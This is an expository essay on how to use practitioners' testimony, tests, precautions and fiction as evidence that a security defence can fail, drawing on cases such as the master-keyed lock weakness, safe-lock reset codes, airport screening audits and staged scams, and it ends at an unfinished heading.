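# Using practitioners' knowledge to test whether a security or safety defence could fail

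## Failure claims and the evidence that can support them

A defence is any device, rule, person or procedure meant to prevent a specified harm. Examples include a lock, a bank's rule that two people must approve a large payment, an airport screener, and a filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions. Practitioners, meaning people with working experience of making, operating, testing or attacking a defence, often know weaknesses in it that its documentation leaves out. Security engineers, regulators and AI developers use this knowledge to judge whether a defence could fail and which precautions are worth taking, usually by interviewing practitioners or asking them for probabilities.

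A failure claim states that a named defence can fail, or how often it fails, against a named threat under stated conditions. In an office building with a master-key system, for example, each tenant's key opens one door and the caretaker's master key opens all of them. "Someone with one ordinary key can defeat this system" is a failure claim. The computer-security researcher Matt Blaze (2003), in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, reported that this is true of most master-keyed locks, because someone with one lock and its ordinary key can produce the master key.

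### What a failure claim has to name

The office question leaves several details unspecified. Blaze mentions lock designs that resist the method, so the answer depends on which locks the building has. It also depends on how long the key-holder can spend alone with a lock, and on whether "defeat" means making a working master key or walking into an office unnoticed. The number of keys matters too. Robert Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, answered Blaze's paper on a mailing list by recalling a locksmiths' convention where he and others worked out a hotel's master key from four or five of its other keys. His first-hand testimony supports a failure claim about an attacker with four or five keys, but it doesn't show whether one key would have been enough.

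Ratings for doors and fences show how to specify a failure claim fully. BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), a British standard for intruder-resistant products, gives each product a letter and a number. The letter, from A to H, sets the tool kit and the number of attackers (one up to E, two from F). The number, from 1 to 20, is the minimum delay in minutes that the locked product must provide. An ordinary door misses its rating if, in any attack test, the testers can pass through it a block with an elliptical cross-section of 400 by 225 millimetres, which stands in for a person's body. The minutes count only the time when a tool is at work, not rests or changes of tool, so a test for a five-minute rating can last up to twenty minutes by the clock.

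The standard also lists the attacks it excludes, including explosives, vehicle impact, chemicals, and climbing over or tunnelling under a fence. A burglar who climbs a highly rated fence has therefore not shown that the rating is wrong. Richard Hilson, in *Security Perimeters*, adds that the tool kits reflect what criminals could get when the standard was last revised, and that the assessment covers only the tested unit, not what the installer does afterwards. Hilson is sales director of an access-control firm and has some interest in telling buyers that a certificate is not enough. Still, his article cites a police report of thieves who cut through a business's fence with an angle grinder, which is decent evidence about the tools now in use. Hilson does not say whether that fence was rated, so the report is not evidence about rated fences.

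In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do, and a claim without one is nearly meaningless. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) points out that any system can withstand an adversary who sees and changes nothing, while none can withstand an omnipotent one. Claims based on tests also need a threat model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, applies a strict rule that a study of one fixed attack on one fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence or can keep adjusting. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy*, an audit of schemes that derive encryption keys from biological material, examined 24 security claims from 12 studies and found none fully supported. A missing threat model was one of the recurring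 reasons.

A claim about the future also needs a time limit. Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, discusses the claim that someone will guess a six-character password. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but no period of safe use can refute the claim, because someone could still guess the password later. Phrases such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" also make a claim impossible to refute, because anyone can explain a failed attack by saying that the attacker was not motivated enough. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which an observation would count against the claim. "Someone will guess this password" becomes testable when restated as "in a population of accounts like this one, at least one in a thousand will fall to guessing within a year".

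### Can fail, how often it fails, cannot fail

A possibility claim is a claim that the defence can fail at least once, and one sound case proves it. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) recounts how a single contestant broke into all four major web browsers at the Pwn2Own hacking contest. This proved that those versions could be broken into, however many millions of people had used them without trouble.

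A case is sound only if it involves the defence that the claim names, the attacker and conditions match those in the claim, and the harm really happened. Someone who walks through a door that is shut but not locked has not defeated the lock, and LPS 1175 treats a door in that state as having no intruder resistance. Broadening the conditions makes a possibility claim easy to prove but nearly useless. Herley notes that "a bad outcome can occur", on its own, means only that whatever the defence does not make impossible can happen.

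A frequency claim states how often the defence fails, so it needs a count of attempts as well as failures. The contest result does not supply that count. A failed LPS 1175 test does not supply it either, because the testers choose the methods they expect to work fastest and a single success is enough to deny the rating. This is a sensible way to look for a weakness but a poor way to estimate what share of burglars would get through, since burglars do not all choose the best method and many never try.

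In 2015, government auditors running covert tests at American airports carried weapons and fake explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to Micah Zenko in *How Not to Red Team*. The failure rate was about 96 per cent. If the 70 attempts were representative of such attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 88 to 99 per cent, so even a small test can estimate a rate this extreme fairly precisely.

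It is harder to say whether they were a fair sample. The auditors had no special training, so skilled smugglers might have done even better. The same checkpoint can also have quite different measured failure rates depending on who tests it. In a separate testing programme that Zenko describes, screeners caught fewer prohibited items when outside contractors ran the tests than when local staff did, probably because the screeners could recognise the local testers. The public record is also thin. Inspector General John Roth (2016) told a Senate committee that the detailed results were classified, and the figure of 67 in 70 reached the public through a leak. Fortune (2017) reported an unnamed source's estimate that the failure rate in later tests was "in the ballpark" of 80 per cent. It would be rash to treat the difference between the two figures as a measured improvement.

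The same gap exists for AI systems. Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, can reveal a plausible way for a safeguard to fail, but *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns against treating such findings as estimates of how common the failure is in use. Tests can also miss failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent relying on outdated information, which may become apparent only when people use the system for real work.

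The remaining claim is that a defence cannot fail, which contradicts every possibility claim within its scope. Observation cannot establish this, but a record without failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a trial. By this rule, 300 attacks without a break-in are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 1 in 100.

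Two further questions from medicine also apply to defences. Before anyone reads much into "no events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the researchers followed for how long. A bank that looks for fraud only when customers complain will undercount it. Attackers, unlike side effects, also learn. Someone who finds a way in can use it again the next day and tell others, so the success rate over the first 300 attempts may be a poor guide to the next 300.

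For software, proof partly gets round these problems. Böhme's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do). Its developers wrote some 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, and proved among other things that the kernel keeps secrets confidential. Four years later, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in processing time. It violated the confidentiality guarantee because it fell outside the model in which the proof held. So "cannot fail" is defensible when it means "cannot fail in these ways, given these assumptions". Neither a proof nor a track record is enough to support the claim without that qualification.

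### Sources of evidence

Evidence for a failure claim comes from several sources, some closer to an actual failure than others. Records of past failures, such as police reports or a bank's fraud losses, describe real attackers under real conditions, but they seldom include attempts that the defence stopped or failures that nobody noticed. Testers can control the conditions and count the attempts, but they may not behave like attackers.

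Practitioners' testimony covers what they have seen, done or heard from colleagues. Their own precautions also count, since guarding against a weakness is a sign of what a person believes about it. Practitioners can disagree widely. Herley cites a survey of 231 computer-security experts who differed greatly over which protective measures mattered most for ordinary users. Where nobody has a usable count, an analyst can use expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining, recording and combining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities. The resulting numbers are still judgements, and their worth depends on how accurate the experts' earlier estimates have been.

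Speculation is an argument, based on a proposed mechanism rather than an observed case, that a defence could fail. It can be a very good reason to run a test, as when an engineer traces how a particular fault would defeat a particular alarm. Fictional evidence is an invented story treated as an observed case, such as a heist film cited to show that thieves can break into a vault.

### Weighing evidence with odds

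All of these can go through the same piece of arithmetic, a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that the claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds before considering the new evidence. A good starting point for them is the base rate, which is how often similar claims about similar defences have turned out true. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives "Bayes factor" as another name. The posterior odds are the odds after considering the new evidence.

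Suppose the office building has a newer lock design, which its maker sells as proof against anyone with one ordinary key. An analyst finds that about one in five such designs has failed anyway, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A locksmith who services the system then says that one key is enough. The analyst reckons that the locksmith would say this with probability 90 per cent if it were true, and 30 per cent if it were false, perhaps from confusing the design with an older one or from hoping to sell a replacement. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. The posterior odds are 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, about 43 per cent. (The scenario is invented; the numbers are those of a medical example in Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016).)

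The testimony favours the claim by a factor of three, but the claim is still more likely false than true. People often confuse the strength of the evidence for a claim with the probability that the claim is true, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, asks experts to make clear that strong support for a proposition does not by itself make it the more likely one.

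A "no" from the locksmith would have been stronger evidence than a "yes". If those are the only possible answers, the probability of a "no" is 10 per cent when the claim is true and 70 per cent when it is false. The ratio is 1/7, which lowers the odds that the claim is true to 1 to 28, a probability of about 3 per cent. The locksmith is too ready to say that locks can be beaten, so a "yes" is weak evidence and a "no" is fairly strong evidence.

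The 90 and the 30 are guesses, but rough upper and lower bounds on their ratio can still be useful, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the analyst is sure only that the ratio lies between 2 and 5, the probability after the locksmith's "yes" lies between 33 and 56 per cent. That range is too wide to settle the matter, but perhaps narrow enough to justify paying for a test. A second locksmith's "yes" would multiply the odds again, but by the full ratio only if the two had reached their views independently. A film scene showing the trick would barely change the odds, because a screenwriter can invent it whether or not it works.

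A demonstration is much stronger evidence. If the locksmith makes a master key from one tenant's key and opens every door while the analyst watches, that result would be almost impossible if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio might be in the thousands, limited only by the chance of a trick or a mix-up, such as a master key already in the locksmith's pocket. The analyst could then treat the possibility claim as proved, but would still not know how often anyone does this to real offices.

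## What practitioners know about weaknesses and precautions

A locksmith who can make a master key while an analyst watches has probably known how for years. Whether the locksmith would have mentioned it depends partly on how they came to know it and on who would be harmed if it got out. It helps to distinguish four kinds of practitioner: makers design and sell a defence, operators run and maintain it, testers try to beat it with permission, and attackers try to beat it without permission.

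One person can do several of these jobs. Darlington, the former locksmith who helped work out a hotel's master key at a convention, says that explaining such a result to the management was sometimes "an easy way to make a quick buck", because it could win a contract to replace all the locks. A locksmith like this services locks, tests them and sells new ones, so an analyst has to ask which job a remark is based on.

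### What each kind sees, misses and hides

Makers know what a design is meant to withstand and what shortcuts it contains. Many electronic safe locks, for instance, open with either the owner's code or one set by the manufacturer. US Senator Wyden (2024) warned the country's counterintelligence centre that makers do not prominently advertise these reset codes. One large maker, Sargent and Greenleaf, had confirmed to Wyden's office that many of its locks have them. Its written policy describes the codes as a way to help families who have lost their own.

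Makers see less of what happens after the sale, and they have financial reasons to keep quiet. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press account of one such case. Two researchers, Omo and Rowley, found two ways to open safe locks made by Securam, one through a feature intended for locksmiths. Securam threatened to refer the matter to its lawyers as trade libel if they went public. It now says it will update its locks but has no plans to fix those already sold.

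Operators know how people use the defence in practice, including which rules everybody gets round. Stajano and Wilson (2009), in *Understanding scam victims*, give an example from a university computing department. The administrators cut off remote access for anyone whose settings accepted connections from every address. Users who kept getting locked out then listed patterns so broad that they admitted nearly every address. An administrator who checked only that each user had filled in the setting would have thought the defence was working. The users knew it wasn't, but telling the administrator would have meant admitting what they had done. Operators are also unlikely to notice an attack that leaves no trace, and copying a master key usually leaves none.

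Testers can say exactly which methods worked against which defences. In *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, Sassaman (2003) recalls that an employee of a Silicon Valley company asked for a test of how close an intruder could get to the centre of one of its buildings. The building had a magnetically sealed front door, a hand scanner and fairly good locks. Sassaman got inside with three everyday objects, and argues that the lock is rarely an attacker's easiest way in. Like the door ratings, such a test does not show how often real burglars would succeed. Testers also owe their clients some discretion (Sassaman does not name the company), and a tester who sells repairs has a motive to exaggerate.

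Attackers learn by attacking real targets with money at stake, and they often find weaknesses before defenders do. Blaze's *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* reprints an 1853 passage in which the lockmaker A. C. Hobbs says that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". Attackers keep quiet to stay out of prison, and because a method works for longer if nobody guards against it. They tend not to know how a defence works internally. For example, a burglar who runs from an alarm may never find out what set it off.

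In a large criminal organisation, an attacker may not see the whole attack. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders of romance-baiting scams, in which workers in guarded compounds befriend strangers online and managers then draw them into fake investments. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff only made first contact and built trust, then passed the victim to senior people, who took the money. Someone in such a role can describe the conversations first-hand but might know about the theft only by hearsay. One trafficked worker did not know whether the group had built its own fake investment websites, and repeated what a team leader had said about how cheap they were.

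### Knowledge that can go into words, and skill that cannot

Practitioners can write down some of what they know, and a stranger can then use it. Other knowledge, which philosophers call tacit knowledge, shows only when they are doing the work. The difference affects both the threat model and how an analyst should collect evidence.

The master-key method can be explained in words. In a simple test reported by John Schwartz of The New York Times, Marc Weber Tobias, a lock expert who advises the police, gave instructions and materials to a 15-year-old in South Dakota, who made a working master key. Eastlake (2003) forwarded the story in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)* with the scornful comment that anyone with enough skill or the right equipment could pick the lock faster anyway. That may well be true, but picking takes practice, and a method that a teenager can follow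 from instructions adds far more people to the threat model.

In fraud, more of what practitioners know is skill that they can't pass on by explaining it. Paul Wilson, a magician and co-author of the scam study, has watched many street gangs run three-card monte, in which passers-by bet on which of three cards is the winner. He knows how the dealer secretly switches the cards, yet Stajano and Wilson say that nobody can tell by watching whether an experienced dealer has done it. In another scam, staged for television, Wilson played a policeman and noticed almost at once that the victim would do nearly anything to get out of trouble. When told to stay put, the man sat in a chair for over 20 minutes. Wilson can explain afterwards that people defer to authority, but that explanation doesn't teach anyone to judge within seconds how far a particular victim would go. An analyst who wants to know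 whether a fraudster could do the same to a bank clerk would learn more from a demonstration than from an interview.

People can also turn a skill into written instructions over time. The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied give workers scripts and playbooks so that those with no experience can start quickly. A Malaysian survivor said that "we just had to copy and paste", though workers also had long training in how to give the victim "emotional value". Thousands of ordinary workers may therefore become able to defeat a defence that once failed only against a few gifted con artists, even if the defence hasn't changed.

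### The master-key case

By September 2002, Blaze, then at AT&T Labs, had mostly finished the work on master-keyed locks and had tried the method, with the owners' permission, on institutional systems from half a dozen manufacturers. Robinson (2003) reports in *Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks Fall to Cryptographic Attack* that it produced the master key every time, after a few minutes' work. Details then circulated quietly among the lock trade, the police and security researchers, according to *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze's (2003) fact sheet for building owners. A draft leaked onto the internet, and Schwartz's story appeared on 23 January 2003.

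Locksmiths responded with angry letters. Blaze reported that most of them said both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. A few added that it couldn't possibly work, because the author was an egghead who knew nothing about locks. Blaze called the letters self-cancelling, which is only partly fair. If "everyone" meant every locksmith, the two common complaints are consistent, because the trade could know about the method and still want to keep it from the public. The claim that the method couldn't work does conflict with calling it dangerous, and Blaze's and Tobias's tests had already refuted that claim. The two common complaints are stronger evidence of the weakness than they seem, because both concede that it exists and they came from people who would have preferred it to stay unpublished.

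There is good evidence that the locksmith trade knew the technique. Lloyd Seliber, the head instructor of master-key classes at the lock company Schlage, told Schwartz that Schlage taught it in its training programme for locksmiths. Darlington wrote that every locksmith who had taken the trade association's master-keying course knew it. Locksmith Ledger's *The Case Against Master Keying* (2003) said the industry had known of it "for a long time". That article is dated March but treats the New York Times story as a rumour, so its author evidently wrote it before there was any public accusation to answer. These witnesses may all have learned the technique from the same few teachers, but their accounts would still be evidence that the trade taught it.

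They are less reliable on how long the trade had known. Seliber and Eastlake both said 150 years, Darlington said more than 100, and Blaze heard over half a century. Blaze has since estimated that master keying itself was about a century old in 2003. If he is right, nobody can have known of the weakness for 150 years.

The claim that "everyone knew" was also an exaggeration. The Ledger mentions a California locksmith who discovered the method independently and described it at the trade's 2002 convention, which suggests that not every locksmith had been taught it. Many who did know the technique thought of it as a tool of the trade. Schwartz found that trade journals had mentioned versions of it in passing, usually as a way to replace a lost master key. Blaze (2003), in the same mailing-list thread as Eastlake and Sassaman, answered a correspondent who had learned it in 1997 for the opposite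 purpose, finding a tenant's key from the master. People can evidently use a technique for years without thinking that it shows how the product they sell could fail, so an analyst who had asked these locksmiths whether the system was secure might have got a sincere yes.

The evidence about customers is thinner, but it suggests fairly clearly that they generally didn't know about the weakness. When told that Seliber taught the method, Tobias answered that security managers didn't know about it. Tobias was rewriting a police guide to locks because of Blaze's paper. According to Robinson, many facility managers told Blaze that they would now change the system in their buildings, which is hard to explain if they had already known. The Ledger's author feared a deluge of questions from customers, so presumably few had been asking. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, somewhat overstates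 the case by saying that customers had been "completely oblivious" for over a century. Nobody had surveyed them, and the hotel managers in Darlington's story did hear about the problem, from locksmiths who hoped to sell them new locks.

On a cryptography mailing list, the programmer Bram Cohen asked Blaze why he hadn't consulted a single locksmith before calling the attack new. "Of course I did," Blaze replied. Blaze didn't name anyone in the reply, but had acknowledged comments from Seliber and Tobias, among others. Blaze had also told Schwartz that other people had probably discovered the attack earlier, and claimed only to be the first to work out all the details and write them down.

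Cohen also asked how common the various ways of breaking in were in practice, and nobody in the dispute had a figure. Schneier cites a thief who made a master key to some safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole jewels worth 1.5 million Australian dollars. Blaze told Robinson about what sounds like the same theft, but added that the thief might not have used this exact method. The case shows that thieves want master keys, but not how many had used this weakness to get one.

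The trade had arguments for its silence. Sassaman reported a prevailing opinion in physical security that customers are not the best judges of the threats they face, and added that most won't pay for better locks. Blaze recalls locksmiths arguing that the flaw would be so troublesome and expensive to fix that everybody was better off not discussing it. That argument has some merit, because someone has to replace locks door by door. But keeping quiet spared the people who made that decision an expensive problem and left customers, who had no say, at risk of burglary.

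### Precautions as evidence

Someone who won't discuss a weakness may still guard against it. Blaze says that on meeting a friend who lives behind a master-keyed lock, the very first thing to do is make the friend change it for one with a single key. In an emergency somebody may then have to break the door down, and Blaze thinks the peace of mind is worth the repair. The argument from a precaution like this to a weakness has several premises:

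1. The holder pays a noticeable cost for the precaution.
2. The holder chose it, knowing what it does.
3. It would do the holder little good unless the defence could fail.
4. People seldom pay for something that they expect to do them little good.
5. So the holder believes that the defence can fail.
6. The holder is in a position to know.
7. So the defence probably can fail.

The cost gives a rough idea of how strongly the holder believes it. Suppose a precaution costs c and removes a share r of the risk, and a failure would cost L. A person who simply weighs up the money will pay only if the probability p of a failure satisfies

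p > c / (r × L)

A shopkeeper who spends $300 on a second lock to halve the chance of losing $30,000 of stock must think that chance would otherwise be more than 2 per cent over the life of the lock. If the stock is worth $3 million, the shopkeeper need only think the chance is above 1 in 5,000. A cheap precaution against a huge loss is therefore very weak evidence that the buyer thinks a failure is likely. Cautious people may buy the lock at even lower chances, because they will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster.

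A holder who takes a precaution out of habit may not have chosen it knowingly. A caretaker who bolts a second door every night because the last caretaker did may have no opinion about whether the first door is secure. The habit might come from an earlier caretaker's belief, perhaps about a lock that the owners replaced long ago.

A shopkeeper who fits a second lock to get a lower insurance premium would gain even if the first lock were perfect, so the second lock is weak evidence that the shopkeeper doubts the first. The insurer may have learned something from its claims records, though, so it makes sense to ask. Advice from people who sell precautions has a similar problem. The Ledger recommended expensive high-security locks and told locksmiths that there was "no better time than now to stock up". The customer would pay and the locksmith would make the sale, so the advice is weak evidence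 of what either of them believed.

People who act only to comply with a rule may have no belief about the danger. The university users who let in nearly every address complied with the administrators' rule without guarding against anything. In such cases, any belief about the danger is held by whoever wrote the rule.

The US Defense Department told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2023 that manufacturer reset codes on safe locks are a security threat, and that locks approved for government use may not have them. The published standard doesn't mention the codes. The department said that spelling out the ban would have meant identifying a series of other covert ways to open the locks. Wyden complained that the government had quietly protected itself and left the public in the dark. Whichever explanation is right, the department can't have meant an unannounced ban to reassure anybody, so the ban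 is fairly strong evidence that the department's experts believed the codes were a threat. A government office's purchase of an approved lock is not further evidence, because the office would have to buy one whatever its staff thought.

In 2025 Omo and Rowley publicly disclosed ways to open Securam locks, including one that used the locksmiths' feature. This feature is the kind of override that the department distrusted, though it may not be the same as a reset code. Someone who had noticed the ban earlier would have had good reason to test the locks for such an override.

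Likelihood ratios show how quickly such evidence weakens. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60 per cent of locksmiths who believe a lock is weak fit a second one at home, compared with 15 per cent of those who trust it. The second lock then has a likelihood ratio of 60/15, or 4, as evidence that a locksmith believes the first is weak. Suppose also that 80 per cent of locksmiths would believe this of a weak lock and 20 per cent of a sound one. The chance of seeing a second lock is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.51 if the first is weak, and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.24 if it is sound. The ratio is therefore only about 2 as evidence that the lock is actually weak. If insurers required everyone to fit a second lock, the ratio would be 1, and the precaution would be no evidence of a weakness.

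Precautions can point to a weakness, but their absence is much weaker evidence that a defence is sound. Lock designs that resist Blaze's attack had long been on sale, and hardly anyone bought them. One type has a master ring, a second ring-shaped part inside the lock that keeps the master key separate from the ordinary ones. Blaze wrote in 2003 that such designs had all but disappeared, apart from a few commercial locks in one maker's catalogue and, reportedly, some prison locks, and never came across one in the field tests. An analyst who took the low sales of resistant locks as evidence that ordinary ones had no serious flaw would have been wrong for decades.

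Blaze attributed the poor sales to customers and locksmiths not knowing why the designs mattered. Cost probably played a part too, since Robinson reports that these locks were somewhat more expensive. Seliber told Schwartz that Schlage recommended protective measures to architects and builders, mainly locks whose blank keys are harder to buy. These would have added only 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of each door, but builders were often told to choose something cheaper, with a joke about ninjas on the roof. One correspondent thought that master-ring locks were easier to pick, but Blaze answered that they were considerably harder. Any of these explanations would account for poor sales whether or not the ordinary locks were sound, so the poor sales are almost no evidence that they were.

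The few sales of the resistant design don't prove that the buyers knew of the flaw either. Robinson says that manufacturers developed the design to allow more elaborate hierarchies of master keys, not to stop an attack, and a prison might have bought it for that reason alone. A missing precaution is some evidence against a serious threat when the owner understands the threat, would bear the loss and could fix the problem cheaply. Most building owners in 2003 did not understand the threat.

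### What con artists know about their victims

The fullest attempt to pass attackers' knowledge on to security engineers came out of a television programme. For the BBC's *The Real Hustle*, Wilson and Alexis Conran researched the scams most common in Britain. With Jessica-Jane Clement, they then carried out hundreds of them on members of the public in front of hidden cameras. Afterwards they explained the trick to the victims, returned their money and asked for permission to broadcast. Wilson and Frank Stajano, a computer scientist at Cambridge, went through dozens of these scams looking for patterns in the victims' behaviour. The peer-reviewed version, by Stajano and Wilson (2011), gives seven principles:

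- Distraction: people absorbed in one thing miss what else is going on.
- Social compliance: people obey apparent authority without checking it.
- Herd: suspicious people relax when others seem to be taking the same risk.
- Dishonesty: victims who joined in something shady are reluctant to go to the police.
- Kindness: people like to help, and a fraudster can ask them to.
- Need and greed: people question an offer less when they badly want it.
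- Time: people in a hurry reason less.

The best scams reveal weaknesses that the maker of a defence could easily overlook. Shops across Europe had come to rely on special pens that detect forged banknotes. Forgers struggled to make notes that would fool the pens, so some con artists gave shops fake pens instead. A laboratory test of the real pen would have missed this weakness, which was that staff would accept a pen from someone who looked like a police officer.

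The principles are a classification that other people could have drawn up differently. The 2009 version of the list included Deception but not Kindness. Stajano and Wilson say that the particular seven matter less than recognising that a small set of such patterns exists. Some of the principles have independent support. Psychologists at the University of Exeter studied postal and email scams by interviewing victims, analysing fraudulent letters and sending out a fake one of their own. Stajano and Wilson match the Exeter findings to four of the seven principles: social compliance, herd, need and greed, and time. They also point to a precaution against time pressure, the cooling-off period that British law gives people who sign a credit agreement at home. This precaution is modest evidence by the test above, because legislators evidently believed that hurried buyers make mistakes, but it was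 lenders who paid for it.

The evidence is limited because the scams were performed for television. Scams such as the lottery-ticket fraud, which usually runs over several days or even weeks, had to fit into a short item. Wilson redesigned the sleight of hand in a currency-exchange scam because the camera could not follow the original. The show also favoured successful scams. In a fake recruitment agency, one woman who worked with the police to help fraud victims refused to give her details, and the producer cut her from the programme over Wilson's protests. Because refusals are missing, the broadcasts can't be used to estimate how often a scam succeeds.

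The victims were also unrepresentative of the public. In 2011, newspapers alleged that some of them were paid actors. The BBC Trust found that nobody had hired them to act, but the producers had found them on websites whose users were hoping to get on television, and the Trust concluded that some segments may have misled viewers about this. People who believe they are taking part in another programme may well be more obliging than a barman on an ordinary night. This slightly weakens even the claims that a scam can work, since the conditions were not quite those of a real fraud. Wilson's observations of real monte gangs in New York and London do not have this problem.

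Wilson is also an expert on cheating rather than a career criminal, so much of the attackers' knowledge in the study is second-hand. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed had worked in real scams, though most of the 115 junior workers among them were trafficking survivors. The researchers recruited people through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and accepted only those who were physically safe. This would have made it hard to reach people still working in a compound, who know best how the scams run today.

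## Fiction and speculation as evidence of failure

Wilson and his colleagues staged their scams for television, but they copied frauds that criminals really commit. Although screenwriters can make everything up, people still cite films and novels when they argue about whether a defence could fail, and a few of those stories have influenced policy. The best-known case began in June 1983, when President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He then asked his top general whether something like that could happen.

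### Mechanisms and plots

Speculation and fiction can both describe failures that nobody has observed. Speculation comes with a mechanism that other people can check step by step. For example, in 1967, when the Defense Department was about to launch ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, Willis Ware wrote a paper about the risks. Ware was head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. *Dark Territory*, Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, summarises his argument. A computer in an isolated room was fairly safe, but a network would let many people reach the same data from unprotected places. Someone with the right skills could get into one part of the network and move on to others. Defence contractors also wanted to save money by keeping secret and non-secret files on one machine, so a spy who got into the non-secret files might find a way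 through to the secret ones.

Nobody had broken into ARPANET, because it wasn't running yet. A sceptic could still have asked the contractors whether they meant to mix their files, or tested whether a user of one part of an existing shared computer could reach another part. Lawrence Roberts, ARPANET's chief scientist, objected mainly to the timing and burden of a security requirement. He expected the Russians to need decades to build anything similar, and said the requirement would be like asking the Wright brothers' first aeroplane to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles. Kaplan thinks Roberts was right that it would take decades, but adds that huge networks grew in the meantime without any provision for security.

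A fictional plot is hard to argue with because the writer can change it to meet an objection. If a thief in a film gets past a guard who happens to look away, and a viewer objects that a real guard wouldn't, the writer can give the guard a coughing fit. The film is no worse for the change, but nobody has learned anything about the building, because the writer chose whatever would get the thief in.

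Some stories contain a mechanism by which a defence could fail. An analyst can take it out of the story and check it like any other speculation, whoever thought of it. The mechanism may still be wrong, especially if it depends on many steps. If it has five, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold is only 33 per cent. Even if every step looks sound, it can fail because of a precaution its author had never heard of.

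### Yudkowsky's argument against fictional evidence

Treating a story as a real case is usually called "generalization from fictional evidence". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, coined the term in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* (Nesov, Ravid and steven0461). He makes the full argument in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He says that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the films were true, so their mistake takes some work to explain.

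Yudkowsky begins by pointing out that writers choose events that entertain, and likely events are often dull. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. That might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an invasion, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A burglar who tries forty doors until one is unlocked would also make a poor film.

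Careful writers can't fix this by being more realistic, because a story can't express probabilities. Yudkowsky shows this with a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. The author has to choose one sequence of events, even when the characters don't know what will happen, and readers can't tell which parts the author thought likely.

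Details make a story more vivid, but each one that could be false makes the whole less probable. Suppose the thieves in a heist film have a 1 in 2 chance of learning the guards' rota, then a 1 in 5 chance of disabling the alarm, a 1 in 4 chance of opening the vault before the next patrol, and a 1 in 5 chance of escaping through the sewers. The whole plot has a 1 in 200 chance of working. When people refer to a story by a short name, such as "a *Matrix* scenario", its many details start to look like a single idea.

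An analyst who proves that the robbery in a heist film is absurd has not shown that the vault is safe. The film depicts one route, but the claim that thieves can rob the vault covers every possible route, so it may be far more probable.

Yudkowsky's fourth premise is that a story determines which possibilities people consider at all. He measures the evidence needed to justify considering a possibility in bits, each of which doubles the odds. He treats the world of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, which means roughly one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰. It would take 98 bits of evidence to bring its odds up to about 1 to 4, enough to deserve discussion, and only five more to bring them to 8 to 1. The figures are illustrative, but they show that nearly all the evidence is needed just to make a possibility worth discussing, and someone who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" starts the discussion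 without it.

Stories also influence which questions people ask. *The Matrix* makes people think about armies and who will win, and journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like the film *2001* or the film *A.I.*, as if those were the only options. He says people tend to treat a story they know as an illustrative historical case, and admits to doing so himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then noticed that he was defending the record of a fictional character.

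The premises about drama, probability and detail show that a story is poor evidence. The premises about which possibilities people consider are meant to support a stronger claim, that starting from a story does harm even to people who give it no weight. Yudkowsky supports this claim partly with priming research, in which glimpsing a single word supposedly shifts people's estimates. Many priming experiments have since failed to replicate, so that support is weaker than it looked in 2007. But the point about agendas doesn't depend on priming, because a committee that discusses one film plot all afternoon has less time for other possibilities.

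### Why the likelihood ratio is usually near one

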